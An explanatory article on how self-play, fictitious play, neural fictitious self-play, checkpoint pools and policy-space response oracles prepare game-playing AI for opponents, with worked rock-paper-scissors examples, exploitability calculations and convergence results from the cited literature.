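# Exploiter agents, population-based training and policy-space response oracles: how much of an opponent's possible play they prepare an AI for

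## Why is playing against itself not enough to prepare an AI for every opponent?

Self-play trains an AI for a competitive game by having it play against copies of itself. The AI starts out playing badly, learns from who won, and always has an opponent of about its own strength. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the fields where self-play has led to play beyond human expertise.

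An AI trained by playing against itself can be very strong and still have weaknesses that some opponents can exploit. KataGo learned by self-play, played far better than any human professional, and was the strongest publicly available Go program when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked it. An opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo won more than 97% of their games, even though that opponent loses to amateurs. Several families of training methods try to remove such weaknesses by having the AI play opponents other than its latest self. Whether they remove the weaknesses that matter against people depends on how much of human play those opponents represent, a question that takes a little game theory to state precisely.

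### Games, policies and best responses

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, as when a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The game is symmetric if both players have the same options and swapping seats swaps the payoffs. If $u(a, b)$ is the average payoff of strategy $a$ against strategy $b$, then $u(a, b) = -u(b, a)$ in a symmetric zero-sum game. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, and chess and Go become symmetric if the players draw lots for colours.

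A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its moves. Game theorists call it a strategy. Today it is usually a neural network that takes the position and gives a probability for each legal move. Policies are usually improved by reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays, receives a reward (in a board game often nothing until the final win or loss), and an algorithm adjusts the network so that choices that led to higher rewards become more likely. If the opponent's policy is fixed, the opponent is part of the environment, and the two-player game reduces to an ordinary single-agent learning problem, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*. The tools that train a strong player can therefore also train an opponent to beat one particular player.

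The best response to a policy is the policy that scores highest against it. For example, paper is the best response to always playing rock. A mixed strategy chooses among several strategies at random, with a set probability for each. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns on average at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent. If the game is also symmetric, the value is zero, so an equilibrium player never loses on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

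Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. Timbers and colleagues take the value of the game and subtract what the policy earns against its own best response. With a value of zero, the symmetric case reduces to

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi),$$

the most that any opponent $\pi'$ can win from $\pi$ on average. It cannot be negative, because an opponent can always copy $\pi$ and break even. "Always rock" has exploitability 1, since paper wins every game. A player who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each has exploitability 0.25: paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. The even mixture has exploitability 0. (Conventions differ by a factor of two. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the sum of both players' figures, while Timbers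 and colleagues use the average.)

### How self-play goes round in a circle

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version to beat the latest one. Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors player always plays rock. The second version then learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again, after which the cycle repeats. Exploitability stays at 1 throughout, even though every version beats its predecessor in every game.

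The problem is harder to notice when the cycle is longer. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) uses a family of purely cyclic games, of any size, in which each strategy beats the one before it and loses to the one after it. With a thousand strategies, the learner would win 999 rounds of self-play in a row before returning to its first policy. Someone who monitored only its win rate against the previous version would not see the problem.

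Self-play works when a game is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains that in a fully transitive game every agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$, and the result of a match between $v$ and $w$ depends only on the difference $f(v) - f(w)$. An agent that improves against one opponent therefore improves against all of them. Where win probability follows a rating curve like those chess federations use, self-play also has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent, because a learner much stronger than its opponent wins regardless of what it does and so learns almost nothing. But self-play assumes that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, and this is false in a non-transitive game. Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that any symmetric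 zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they remark that few games are purely one or the other. How much of a problem this is for self-play in a real game depends on how large the cyclic part is and at what skill levels it occurs.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proves that Go, chess, StarCraft and Dota all contain extremely long cycles. The proof depends on how much information players can signal through their moves while the result is still open, which is at least 1,000 bits in Go and at least 36,000 in a ten-minute game of StarCraft or Dota. The number of strategies that can form cycles grows exponentially with that figure. The proof alone shows only that such cycles exist, and the strategies in them may be arbitrarily contrived. But cycles also appear in records of human games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts rock-paper-scissors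 triples in games from two online chess servers, Lichess and FICS. The counts follow the spinning-top shape in the earlier paper's title, with the longest cycles around the middle of the skill range and fewer towards the top.

Wang and colleagues regard their result as evidence against relying on that shape, which suggests that self-play may wander among weak strategies for a while but will meet fewer cycles and make real progress once it reaches high skill. Their attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the cycle includes the strongest play available.

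### Average strength and worst-case strength

The Go program had superb average results, which are the usual measure of strength, but its worst-case result was terrible. An agent that always beats 99 of the 100 opponents in a pool and always loses to the last has a 99% win rate and no defence against that last opponent. Which figure matters depends on who picks the opponent. The average is a fair summary if an anonymous matching service does, but if opponents can study the agent and come back with whatever works, they will look for its worst case.

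*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that their agent AlphaStar rated above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's official online service. AlphaStar played under an anonymous account, and the paper states that these conditions do not directly measure how it would hold up under repeated play. The paper's training experiments show that a method can produce a high rating and still do worse than other methods against particular opponents. Naive self-play earned a high Elo rating (a score computed from match results) but was more "forgetful" than the mixed methods it was compared with. The proxy for forgetting was an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions.

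Two programs can tie against each other even when one is much easier for other opponents to beat. *DeepStack* (2017), the paper on a poker program of that name, compares Act1 and Slumbot, which had finished second and third in an annual computer poker competition. Their head-to-head results were statistically indistinguishable, within 0.02 big blinds per game (the big blind is the larger compulsory bet). But Act1 was less exploitable by 1.3 big blinds per game, as measured by a search procedure that looks for ways to beat a fixed poker program. The paper gives a similar example from rock-paper-scissors. An equilibrium player ties on average with a player who almost always throws rock, but the equilibrium player cannot lose on average to anyone, while the other loses nearly every game to an opponent who notices the habit.

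Exploitability does not measure how hard a program's weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since both lose every game to their best response. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to learn to win, which distinguishes the two programs.

Researchers also cannot compute exploitability for a large game, because the calculation requires a pass through the entire game tree. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and impossible in practice for the no-limit version, with about $10^{160}$, or Go, with about $10^{170}$. Instead, they train an opponent against the frozen agent, and the opponent's winnings are a lower bound on what the best response would win. A successful opponent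 proves that the agent has a weakness, but an unsuccessful one may have been too weak or too briefly trained to find one. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of strategies that survives such a search as a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning only that the resources spent did not refute it.

### What coverage means

If training reached an exact equilibrium, no opponent could win on average. In games the size of Go, optimal play cannot be computed, so it makes sense to ask a narrower question about coverage, meaning how much of real opponents' possible play the agent has been prepared to answer. Three sets of strategies are involved, and it helps to name them.

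The *training population* consists of the policies that the agent met as opponents, along with mixtures of them. Conclusions drawn from a population can be badly wrong about the game. If a population holds only rock and paper, paper looks unbeatable, and the equilibrium of the table of results between the two is to always play paper, which loses every game to scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed yet. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) measures how exploitable a population is by letting its owner choose the best mixture of its members while the opponent can choose any policy in the game. For rock and paper, the best mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, which still loses an average of a third of a point per game to an opponent who plays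 scissors or paper. Adding scissors to the population reduces the loss to zero.

Populations in real games cover an even smaller share of possible play than in the rock-and-paper case. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate that a player in competitive Pokémon can choose among about $10^{139}$ team configurations. Their agents could beat a professional when they trained and played with a single team, but even the method that did best with one team struggled as the number of teams grew.

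The *reachable set* is all the policies that a learning algorithm has a realistic chance of finding, given its network, starting point and budget. It is larger than the population and much smaller than the set of all possible policies in the game. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft policy that has learned to fight with ground units. Any clumsy first attempt at air units makes it do worse, so the reward pushes it back to ground units. Random exploration is very unlikely to hit on the sequence of thousands of steps needed to build an air force and use it well, so naive self-play would almost never find this strategy, even though it is legal and strong.

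*Human play* is what people can carry out. People have limits that a trained network lacks, such as reaction time and the number of actions per minute, so human play excludes a winning policy that needs faster hands than anyone has. Human play also changes, because people copy what works. Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned to perform the paper's attack without computer assistance and beat several superhuman Go programs with it. A strategy that a machine discovers can thus enter human play within weeks, and players who meet the same agent many times will try things that they would never try in a single game.

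The main question about each training method below is how much of human play the training population and the reachable set contain. Part of human play may lie outside both. Vinyals and colleagues expected this, so they started every AlphaStar agent from a network trained to imitate human replays and rewarded some agents for following openings from human games. They did this partly to help exploration and partly to encourage, in their words, "robust behaviour against likely human play". However, whether the population or reachable set contains a strategy is only a rough guide to whether a network is prepared for it. A network may cope with a strategy it never faced because it resembles others it did face, and it may lose to one it faced long ago and has since forgotten how to beat.

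The methods differ in where the opponents come from. Fictitious self-play trains each new version against a uniform mixture of all the earlier ones. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a set of policies, compute a mixture from the table of their results against each other, and add a best response to that mixture. Repeating these steps generalises an older algorithm called double oracle. Exploiter agents train alongside the main agent solely to beat it, which exposes its weaknesses while it is still learning. A league combines these ideas by matching several types of agent, some current and some frozen, against different selections of opponents. Diversity methods also reward new members of the population for behaving differently from the old ones.

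An agent trained by any method can be tested by training an opponent against a frozen copy of it, or by having a person play it repeatedly and look for something that works. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes both tests on one program for the seven-player board game Diplomacy, using a reinforcement learner trained to beat it and expert humans who each repeatedly faced six copies of it. The two tests explore different parts of the game because a person approaches it differently from a trained attacker. The attacker has the advantage of a single fixed target, but it is also produced by a search and may overlook the same regions of the game that the original training overlooked.

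## How does training against all past versions work, and what does it guarantee?

Plain self-play cycles through strategies because each new version learns to beat only the latest one. One fix is to train each new version against all of its predecessors at once. Brown (1951), in *Iterative Solution of Games by Fictitious Play*, proposed such a procedure for computing the solution of a game, decades before anyone trained neural networks by self-play.

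### Fictitious play, round by round

Two players play the same game over and over. In the first round each picks any move. Before every later round, each player counts how often the opponent has played each move so far, treats those frequencies as a mixed strategy, and plays the best response to it. If $A$ is the payoff matrix, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is what the row player earns when row $i$ meets column $j$, and $y_t$ lists how often the opponent has played each column in the first $t$ rounds, then the row player's next move is

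$$i_{t+1} = \arg\max_i \,(A y_t)_i .$$

The column player does the same with the row player's counts. The result is each player's average play, meaning the share of rounds in which the player chose each move.

Berger (2005) notes that the players in Brown's original version updated their beliefs in a different order from those in modern definitions. This does not affect whether the procedure converges in zero-sum games, since the proof below holds whether the players update simultaneously or take turns.

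If both players in rock-paper-scissors start with rock and break ties the same way, they make identical moves forever, so one sequence describes both. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact sequence when ties favor rock over paper and paper over scissors: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks and so on, with each run two moves longer than the last.

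The first few rounds show why the runs occur. After round 1 the record is one rock, so both players choose paper. Against the new record of one rock and one paper, paper would have earned 1 in total, scissors 0 and rock −1, so both choose paper again. After round 3 (one rock, two papers) paper and scissors tie at 1, and the tie goes to paper. After round 4 scissors would have earned 2 and paper only 1, so the players switch to scissors and keep choosing it until rock's total catches up after round 9.

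| Rounds played | Run just finished | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Shares | Next move | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 rock | 1, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | paper | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 papers | 1, 3, 0 | 25%, 75%, 0% | scissors | 0.50 |
| 9 | 5 scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 11%, 33%, 56% | rock | 0.22 |
| 16 | 7 rocks | 8, 3, 5 | 50%, 19%, 31% | paper | 0.19 |
| 25 | 9 papers | 8, 12, 5 | 32%, 48%, 20% | scissors | 0.16 |
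| 36 | 11 scissors | 8, 12, 16 | 22%, 33%, 44% | rock | 0.11 |
| 900 | 59 scissors | 280, 300, 320 | 31%, 33%, 36% | rock | 0.02 |

The shares approach one third each, and the exploitability of the average falls towards zero. But the current move keeps cycling through rock, paper and scissors, more and more slowly, and at every moment it is a single move that loses every game to its counter. At the end of each run of scissors, the exploitability of the average is $2/(3\sqrt{t})$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

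### How fast the averages converge

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the same thing happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game. As the number of rounds grows, the most that an opponent could win against either player's average, beyond the value of the game, shrinks to zero. The proof divides the rounds into long blocks and works by induction on the size of the game. If some move was never a best response during a block, play in that block was equivalent to play in a smaller game without that move, and the theorem for smaller games limits how much the total error can grow. If every move was a best response at some point in the block, the moves' running scores must all be close together, which limits the total error directly. In both cases, the error per round shrinks to zero.

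The averages don't always settle on a single strategy. A game can have many equilibria, and *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) constructs games in which the averages keep moving among them no matter how the players break ties. This doesn't increase exploitability, since every equilibrium strategy gives the same guarantee.

Convergence speed is a bigger problem. Robinson's argument bounds the error after $t$ rounds at order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ for a game where one player has $m$ moves and the other has $n$. With ten moves each, that is $t^{-1/18}$, so halving the bound would take $2^{18}$, or about 260,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is always $t^{-1/2}$, as it is in the rock-paper-scissors run above.

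*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) showed that fictitious play can converge much more slowly than Karlin conjectured. In its example, both players name a number from 1 to $n$, and the row player earns 1 if the numbers match. The error after $t$ rounds can then shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$. The example relies on breaking ties in each round in whatever way slows progress most, and later work found that any fixed priority among tied moves restores Karlin's rate in this game. The example therefore left open whether the conjecture holds when ties play no role.

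Wang built a game with ten moves per player in which no ties occur after the first round, yet the error of fictitious play still shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) extended this to every rate $t^{-1/k}$, using $(k+1)^2-5$ moves, so no single exponent covers all games. They checked the construction in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. With 76 moves the rate is $t^{-1/8}$, so each halving of the error takes 256 times as many rounds.

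It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because people designed these games to make fictitious play converge slowly. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations on games with random payoffs were consistent with Karlin's rate. I think the theory shows that nobody can guarantee a reasonable speed in advance, but not that fictitious play is usually slow.

### What the guarantee requires

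Robinson's theorem is about the average of a player's past strategies, so its guarantee holds only for a player who plays that average. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing moves at random in the recorded proportions. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that trains against all its past versions but then enters a match with its newest version. If the last column of the table were calculated for the newest move instead of the average, every entry would be 1.

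In a game with several moves, the correct average of two policies weights each one by how likely it is to reach the current situation. Suppose that with a weak poker hand, policy A always folds at the first bet, while policy B always calls and then bluffs in the next round. A player who tosses a coin before each hand to choose between them will bluff every time a weak hand reaches the next round, because only B gets there. Averaging the two policies' probabilities equally at that point would give a different result, because it would include what A would do in a situation it never reaches.

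The theorem also assumes exact best responses. Robinson's players look up the best reply in the full payoff matrix, whereas a reinforcement learner finds only an approximate one. Leslie and Collins showed in 2006 that the averages still converge if the approximation error shrinks to zero over time, but their result doesn't cover an error that stays at a fixed size.

Finally, the matrix must list every strategy in the game, because each round's best response is chosen from all possible replies, including ones that nobody has played yet. This is how scissors entered the rock-paper-scissors record in round 5, although neither player had used it before. In a large game, a learning algorithm can choose only among the policies it finds.

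Even when all three conditions hold, the theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games. Lloyd Shapley constructed a non-zero-sum game for two players, with three strategies each, in which fictitious play never converges.

### Fictitious self-play and its neural version

A payoff matrix for poker would need a row for every complete plan of play, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations in the game. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) presents two methods that avoid the matrix. The exact method works through the whole game tree in every iteration and updates the average with the weighting described above. The sampled method, fictitious self-play, uses machine learning instead. In each iteration the agents play some games and store them. Each agent then uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response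 to its opponents' average play, and supervised learning (training on examples of the right answer) to update a model of its own average play.

Sampling helps more in larger games. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards, the exact version was clearly better, but it learned more slowly than the sampled one when the deck had 60 cards. Another test used a game modelled on the last betting round of limit Texas hold'em, with a starting pot of 6 and an expert's estimate of the hands each player might hold. There the sampled version, fictitious self-play, reached an exploitability of 0.11 in 30 seconds, while the exact version was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds (both figures add up the two players' losses). The condition on best responses remained unresolved, as Heinrich and colleagues left open whether the method converges with a fixed amount of computation per iteration. They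 had some reason to think it might, because after a thousand iterations the newest policy makes up only a thousandth of the average, so the previous best response is still nearly right and needs little correction.

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, then built the same idea from neural networks and called it neural fictitious self-play. Each agent has two networks and two memories:

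- The best-response network learns by reinforcement learning from a memory of recent games, including the rewards. It estimates how much each action will earn against the opponents' current behaviour and picks the best.
- The average-policy network learns by imitation from a much larger memory, which records the situations the agent faced and the actions it took while it was playing its best response.

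Imitation lets the agent play the average of its past best responses without storing them all and drawing one before each game, which would take ever more storage. A network learns to predict what those past policies did in each situation, and so reproduces how often they chose each action. The memory it trains on holds only situations that those policies reached, so their actions are weighted correctly without a separate calculation. The agent leaves the average-policy network's own actions out of this memory, since training on them would only teach the network to copy itself.

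For this to work, the second memory has to represent the agent's whole history in a fixed amount of space. Heinrich and Silver used reservoir sampling, which discards entries so that every action ever recorded has the same chance of remaining. When they kept only a window of recent actions, learning in Leduc hold'em diverged.

Each agent also has to play with both networks during training, because agents that always played the average would produce no new best-response behaviour to imitate, while agents that always played the best response would no longer behave like their averages. In Leduc hold'em, each agent therefore played its best response in 10% of games and its average in the rest. When agents played the best response in 50% of games, progress stalled.

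In Leduc hold'em, the best neural agent reached an exploitability of 0.06, about what the exact algorithm typically reaches after 1,000 passes through the game. DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method that plays only its current best response, remained highly exploitable, and so did the average of its behaviour. In full-size limit Texas hold'em, Heinrich and Silver's agent lost to the three best programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 52.1, 17.4 and 13.6 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who always folds loses 750, and expert humans win 40 to 60 at high-stakes online tables. The result was respectable for an agent that started without poker knowledge, although another method had already essentially solved the game in 2015.

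These win rates do not measure worst-case strength. They come from a version that always took the action the average-policy network rated most probable, whereas the theory recommends choosing actions at random according to the network's probabilities. In tests during training against SmooCT, the middle of the three programs, this version lost about 20 thousandths per hand, while the randomising version lost about 50. A program that does not adapt cannot learn to exploit predictable play.

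### Playing against stored checkpoints

Most large projects have used a method that takes less computation. They train one network, save copies of it (checkpoints) at intervals, and draw the opponent for some of the training games from these checkpoints. Drawing uniformly from all of them approximates the opponent mixture of fictitious play. Unlike in fictitious play, the learner takes only a few small steps towards a best response instead of computing one, and the final agent is usually the newest network rather than an average.

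*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) tested how far back the opponents should go. Simulated four-legged "ants" and humanoids learned sumo wrestling against opponents drawn from the latest version only, the most recent 20% of versions, the most recent half, or the entire history. When the resulting agents fought each other, those trained only against the latest version did worst. The usefulness of the oldest opponents seems to depend on the body. An untrained ant in a small arena is still a reasonable opponent, but an untrained humanoid cannot stand up and loses within a few steps, so games against it teach little. Uniform sampling picks such an opponent as often as a strong one.

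OpenAI Five, the program OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The games against past versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", the paper's term for the kind of forgetting that AlphaStar's naive self-play also showed. Every ten iterations, the current version joined the pool of past versions with a quality score equal to the highest in the pool. A past version's score fell when it lost to the current agent and stayed the same when it won, so training concentrated on past versions that could still beat the current agent. Prioritised fictitious self-play, which AlphaStar's league used, is based on a similar idea.

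Playing 80% of games against the latest version and 20% against past versions is very different from fictitious play. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the latest version always plays rock. The learner earns at least 0.6 per game by playing paper, whatever the past versions do, and at most 0.2 by playing rock. It switches to paper, then to scissors, and cycles exactly as plain self-play does. The past versions help more in a game like Dota, where a player can see what the opponent is doing and respond. A single network can then learn one reply to the current version and keep another for an old one, and the 20% of games against past versions discourages it from losing the old reply.

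Keeping only a few checkpoints weakens the link further. Heinrich and Silver compare it to updating the average with large steps, so that new strategies quickly replace old ones. When they used large steps in their exact poker algorithm, exploitability plateaued.

### What a pool of past selves leaves out

Adding checkpoints cannot supply a strategy that the learner never found. Suppose again that the population holds only rock and paper, and that the learner never finds scissors. Fictitious play then produces one rock followed by paper forever. After 100 rounds, the best reply the learner knows wins only 0.01 per game against the average of these strategies, so training appears to have converged. An opponent who plays scissors wins 0.98 per game against the same average, and this figure rises towards 1 as training adds more copies of paper.

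Real learners are in this position whenever a style of play pays off only after many coordinated steps, as with the air units that AlphaStar's designers expected naive self-play to miss. All the checkpoints come from one run, and each is a small modification of the one before, so versions saved close together may be nearly identical. A pool of a thousand checkpoints can therefore contain far fewer than a thousand different ways of playing.

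Even a perfect search for best responses would leave some human play out of the pool. A strategy enters only if it is the best reply to the current mixture, and people often choose something slightly worse, such as an unusual opening that a strong opponent should be able to punish. An exact equilibrium player would lose nothing by not training against such play, but a trained network has no such guarantee and has had little practice in the positions that follow. The exact procedure can also be slow. Daskalakis and Pan cite a result that fictitious play may need exponentially many rounds, relative to the size of the game's description, before either player makes any move that belongs to an equilibrium.

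In *Competitive self play*, Bansal, Mordatch and colleagues at OpenAI report that simulated wrestlers and other competing agents that learned together became closely fitted to each other and failed against opponents with different characteristics. They addressed this by drawing opponents from several policies trained in parallel, as well as from earlier versions. Separate runs can develop differently, which makes the pool of opponents more varied. But if the runs share the same kind of network, reward and starting point, they may all miss the same hard-to-find strategy.

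## How do policy-space response oracles build a set of strategies?

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, however weak or repetitive it is. In rock-paper-scissors, it took 900 rounds to bring the exploitability of its average strategy down to 0.02, although both players had tried all three moves by round 5. The double oracle algorithm solves the same game exactly once it has found all three moves, because it calculates how often to play each one from the table of results between them. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend double oracle to games in which every strategy is a trained neural network.

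### Double oracle

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced double oracle for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent tries to watch it with hidden sensors. The robot's strategies are routes, and the opponent's are sensor placements. There are far too many routes to list in a table. But once the probability of each placement is known, finding the best route is an ordinary shortest-path problem, which a computer solves quickly. A procedure that returns a best response in this way is an oracle, and the algorithm is "double" because each player has one. It works as follows:

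1. Give each player one arbitrary strategy.
2. Write down the table of results between the strategies found so far, and compute an equilibrium of that small game.
3. For each player, use the oracle to find the best response to the opponent's half of the equilibrium. The oracle searches the full game, including strategies that are not in the table.
4. If neither best response earns more than the equilibrium strategy already does, stop. Otherwise add the new strategies to the table and return to step 2.

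In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best response is paper, so the algorithm adds it to the table. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so the algorithm adds scissors next. With all three moves in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No move beats that mix on average, so the algorithm stops after two additions.

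Step 3 also shows how good the current solution is. The two players' best responses give an upper and a lower bound on the value of the full game, so a user who needs only an approximate answer can stop when the bounds are close.

McMahan and colleagues ran the algorithm on seven versions of the robot problem, with 16 to 328 possible sensor placements, and it needed 14 to 47 rounds. The version with 328 placements took 8.4 seconds, compared with 104.2 seconds for solving the whole game at once. The algorithm saves time because an equilibrium may need only a few strategies. In an example with 32 possible placements, four of them made up 99% of the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and the algorithm never had to consider routes that went far out of the way.

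### From moves to trained policies

No shortest-path algorithm can compute a best response in Go or StarCraft. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore replaced the exact oracle with reinforcement learning and called the result PSRO. The rows and columns of the table, called the meta-game, are now whole policies, and the results come from simulated matches.

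The loop starts with a population of one policy, which moves at random. A rule called the meta-strategy solver turns the table of results into a mixture over the population. A new policy then trains against that mixture. Before each game, the program draws an opponent from the mixture and keeps it frozen, so that only the learner changes. After a set amount of training, the program freezes the learner too, adds it to the population, and plays it against every other member to fill in the new row of the table. The solver computes a new mixture, and the loop repeats. The final product is the last mixture, so anyone who uses it draws one policy from the population before each game.

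Filling in the table can take a lot of computation. A population of 100 policies in a symmetric two-player game has 4,950 different pairings to simulate. The number grows much faster with more players, because $n$ players with $K$ policies each produce $K^n$ combinations. Six players with ten policies each have a million.

Lanctot and colleagues pointed out that this loop contains several older methods, which differ only in the solver.

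| Weights that the solver gives | Opponent during training | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
| All on the policy now in training | The learner's current self | Self-play |
| All on the newest finished policy | The previous version | Iterated best response, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors |
| Equal on all finished policies | A random past version | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the table | The population's best mixture against itself | Double oracle |

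The first three solvers don't use the results table. The equilibrium solver uses it to give zero weight to policies that the rest of the population makes obsolete. This saves training time, but those policies never appear as opponents, so new policies get no practice against them or anything similar. Human opponents often play in parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches, and Lanctot and colleagues warned that best responses to an equilibrium may fail to generalise there.

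As a compromise, Lanctot and colleagues used a solver that gives every policy a minimum share. It starts from replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which a strategy's share grows when it does better than the average and shrinks when it does worse. After each step, the solver moves the mixture to the nearest one in which every policy has at least the minimum. With an exploration rate of 0.4 and ten policies, each policy appears in at least 4% of games. They tested several rates in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, and 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability. A rate of 0.1 won more from fixed, weaker opponents.

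The researchers also measured how closely agents that learn together become fitted to each other. They trained pairs of agents side by side in laser tag on small maps, with each agent treating the other as part of the environment, and then paired agents from runs with different random seeds. Average reward fell by 34% on the most open map and by 72% on the map where the agents could see least of each other. Agents from a parallel version of PSRO with ten levels lost only 5.5% and 15% on the same maps when they used the full mixture of policies. When they used only the top-level policy, the loss was 14.7% on the first map and 11.8% on the second, so the mixture reduced the loss only on the first.

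The unfamiliar partners came from the same algorithm, network and reward, so the test doesn't show how the agent would do against people.

### A population that only looks solved

Suppose a PSRO run has found rock, paper and scissors, and the mixture is one third each. The oracle trains a new policy against this mixture, earns nothing, and the run ends with an estimated exploitability of zero. Now suppose that the game has a fourth strategy, W, which scores +1 against rock, +1 against paper and −1/2 against scissors. Against the even mixture W earns

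$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 0.5$$

per game. The population looked solved only because the oracle had not found W.

Adding W changes the equilibrium to 0.2 rock, 0.4 scissors and 0.4 W, with no paper at all. The payoffs against this mixture confirm it:

- Rock earns $0.4 \times 1$ from scissors and loses $0.4 \times 1$ to W, for a total of 0.
- Scissors loses 0.2 to rock and earns $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ from W, for a total of 0.
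- W earns 0.2 from rock and loses $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ to scissors, for a total of 0.
- Paper earns 0.2 from rock and loses 0.4 each to scissors and W, for a total of −0.6.

One missing strategy can therefore change which of the known strategies are worth playing. Paper was a third of the old solution and is not played in the new one. W had this effect even though it loses to scissors, because it does well against the old mixture, which was chosen without W in mind.

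### What it means when the loop stops

Double oracle is guaranteed to find an equilibrium when the game is finite and both oracles are exact. If neither best response improves on the current mixture, no strategy in the full game does, so the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game and not just of the table. The algorithm must eventually reach this point because every earlier round adds at least one new strategy and there are only finitely many, though it may have to add all of them, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

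A reinforcement learning oracle weakens this guarantee because it can miss an improvement that exists. According to the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO still converges if the oracle has some chance of finding a profitable deviation whenever one exists, and if the loop runs for long enough. An oracle that finds W in one attempt out of twenty meets this condition if the run keeps trying. If training always leads the oracle away from W, as early attempts at air units led StarCraft agents back to ground units, the condition is not met and more rounds do not help.

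In practice, runs end after a fixed number of rounds or when the estimated gain falls below a threshold. Either rule can stop a run whose oracle would have found W on a later attempt. The table's entries are also estimates, which adds another source of error. A win rate measured over 1,000 games between equal players has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the solver may shift its weights in response to noise.

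### How many rounds it can take

Even with perfect oracles, the number of rounds can be enormous. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which two players each name a number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players name $n-1$.

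Suppose the largest number found so far is 5. The equilibrium within the table is to name 5. Every larger number beats 5, but 6 wins two points and the rest win only one, so the best response is 6. In the next round the best response is 7, and so on. Double oracle adds one number at a time, and its exploitability stays at 2 until the last step.

This becomes a small game that is slow to solve if the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. With 20 digits, the game needs only a few dozen states, but the players have $2^{20}$ (about a million) numbers to choose from. If both players start in the lower half, the algorithm needs at least 524,288 rounds. Tie-breaking can't lower this minimum, because the equilibrium and the best response are unique in every round.

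The delay occurs because a best response exploits the current opponent as much as possible, and a strategy that does this may not be strong in general. Non-transitivity doesn't explain the delay, because in this example a larger number always beats a smaller one. Nor does a need for a large mixture, because the equilibrium is a single strategy.

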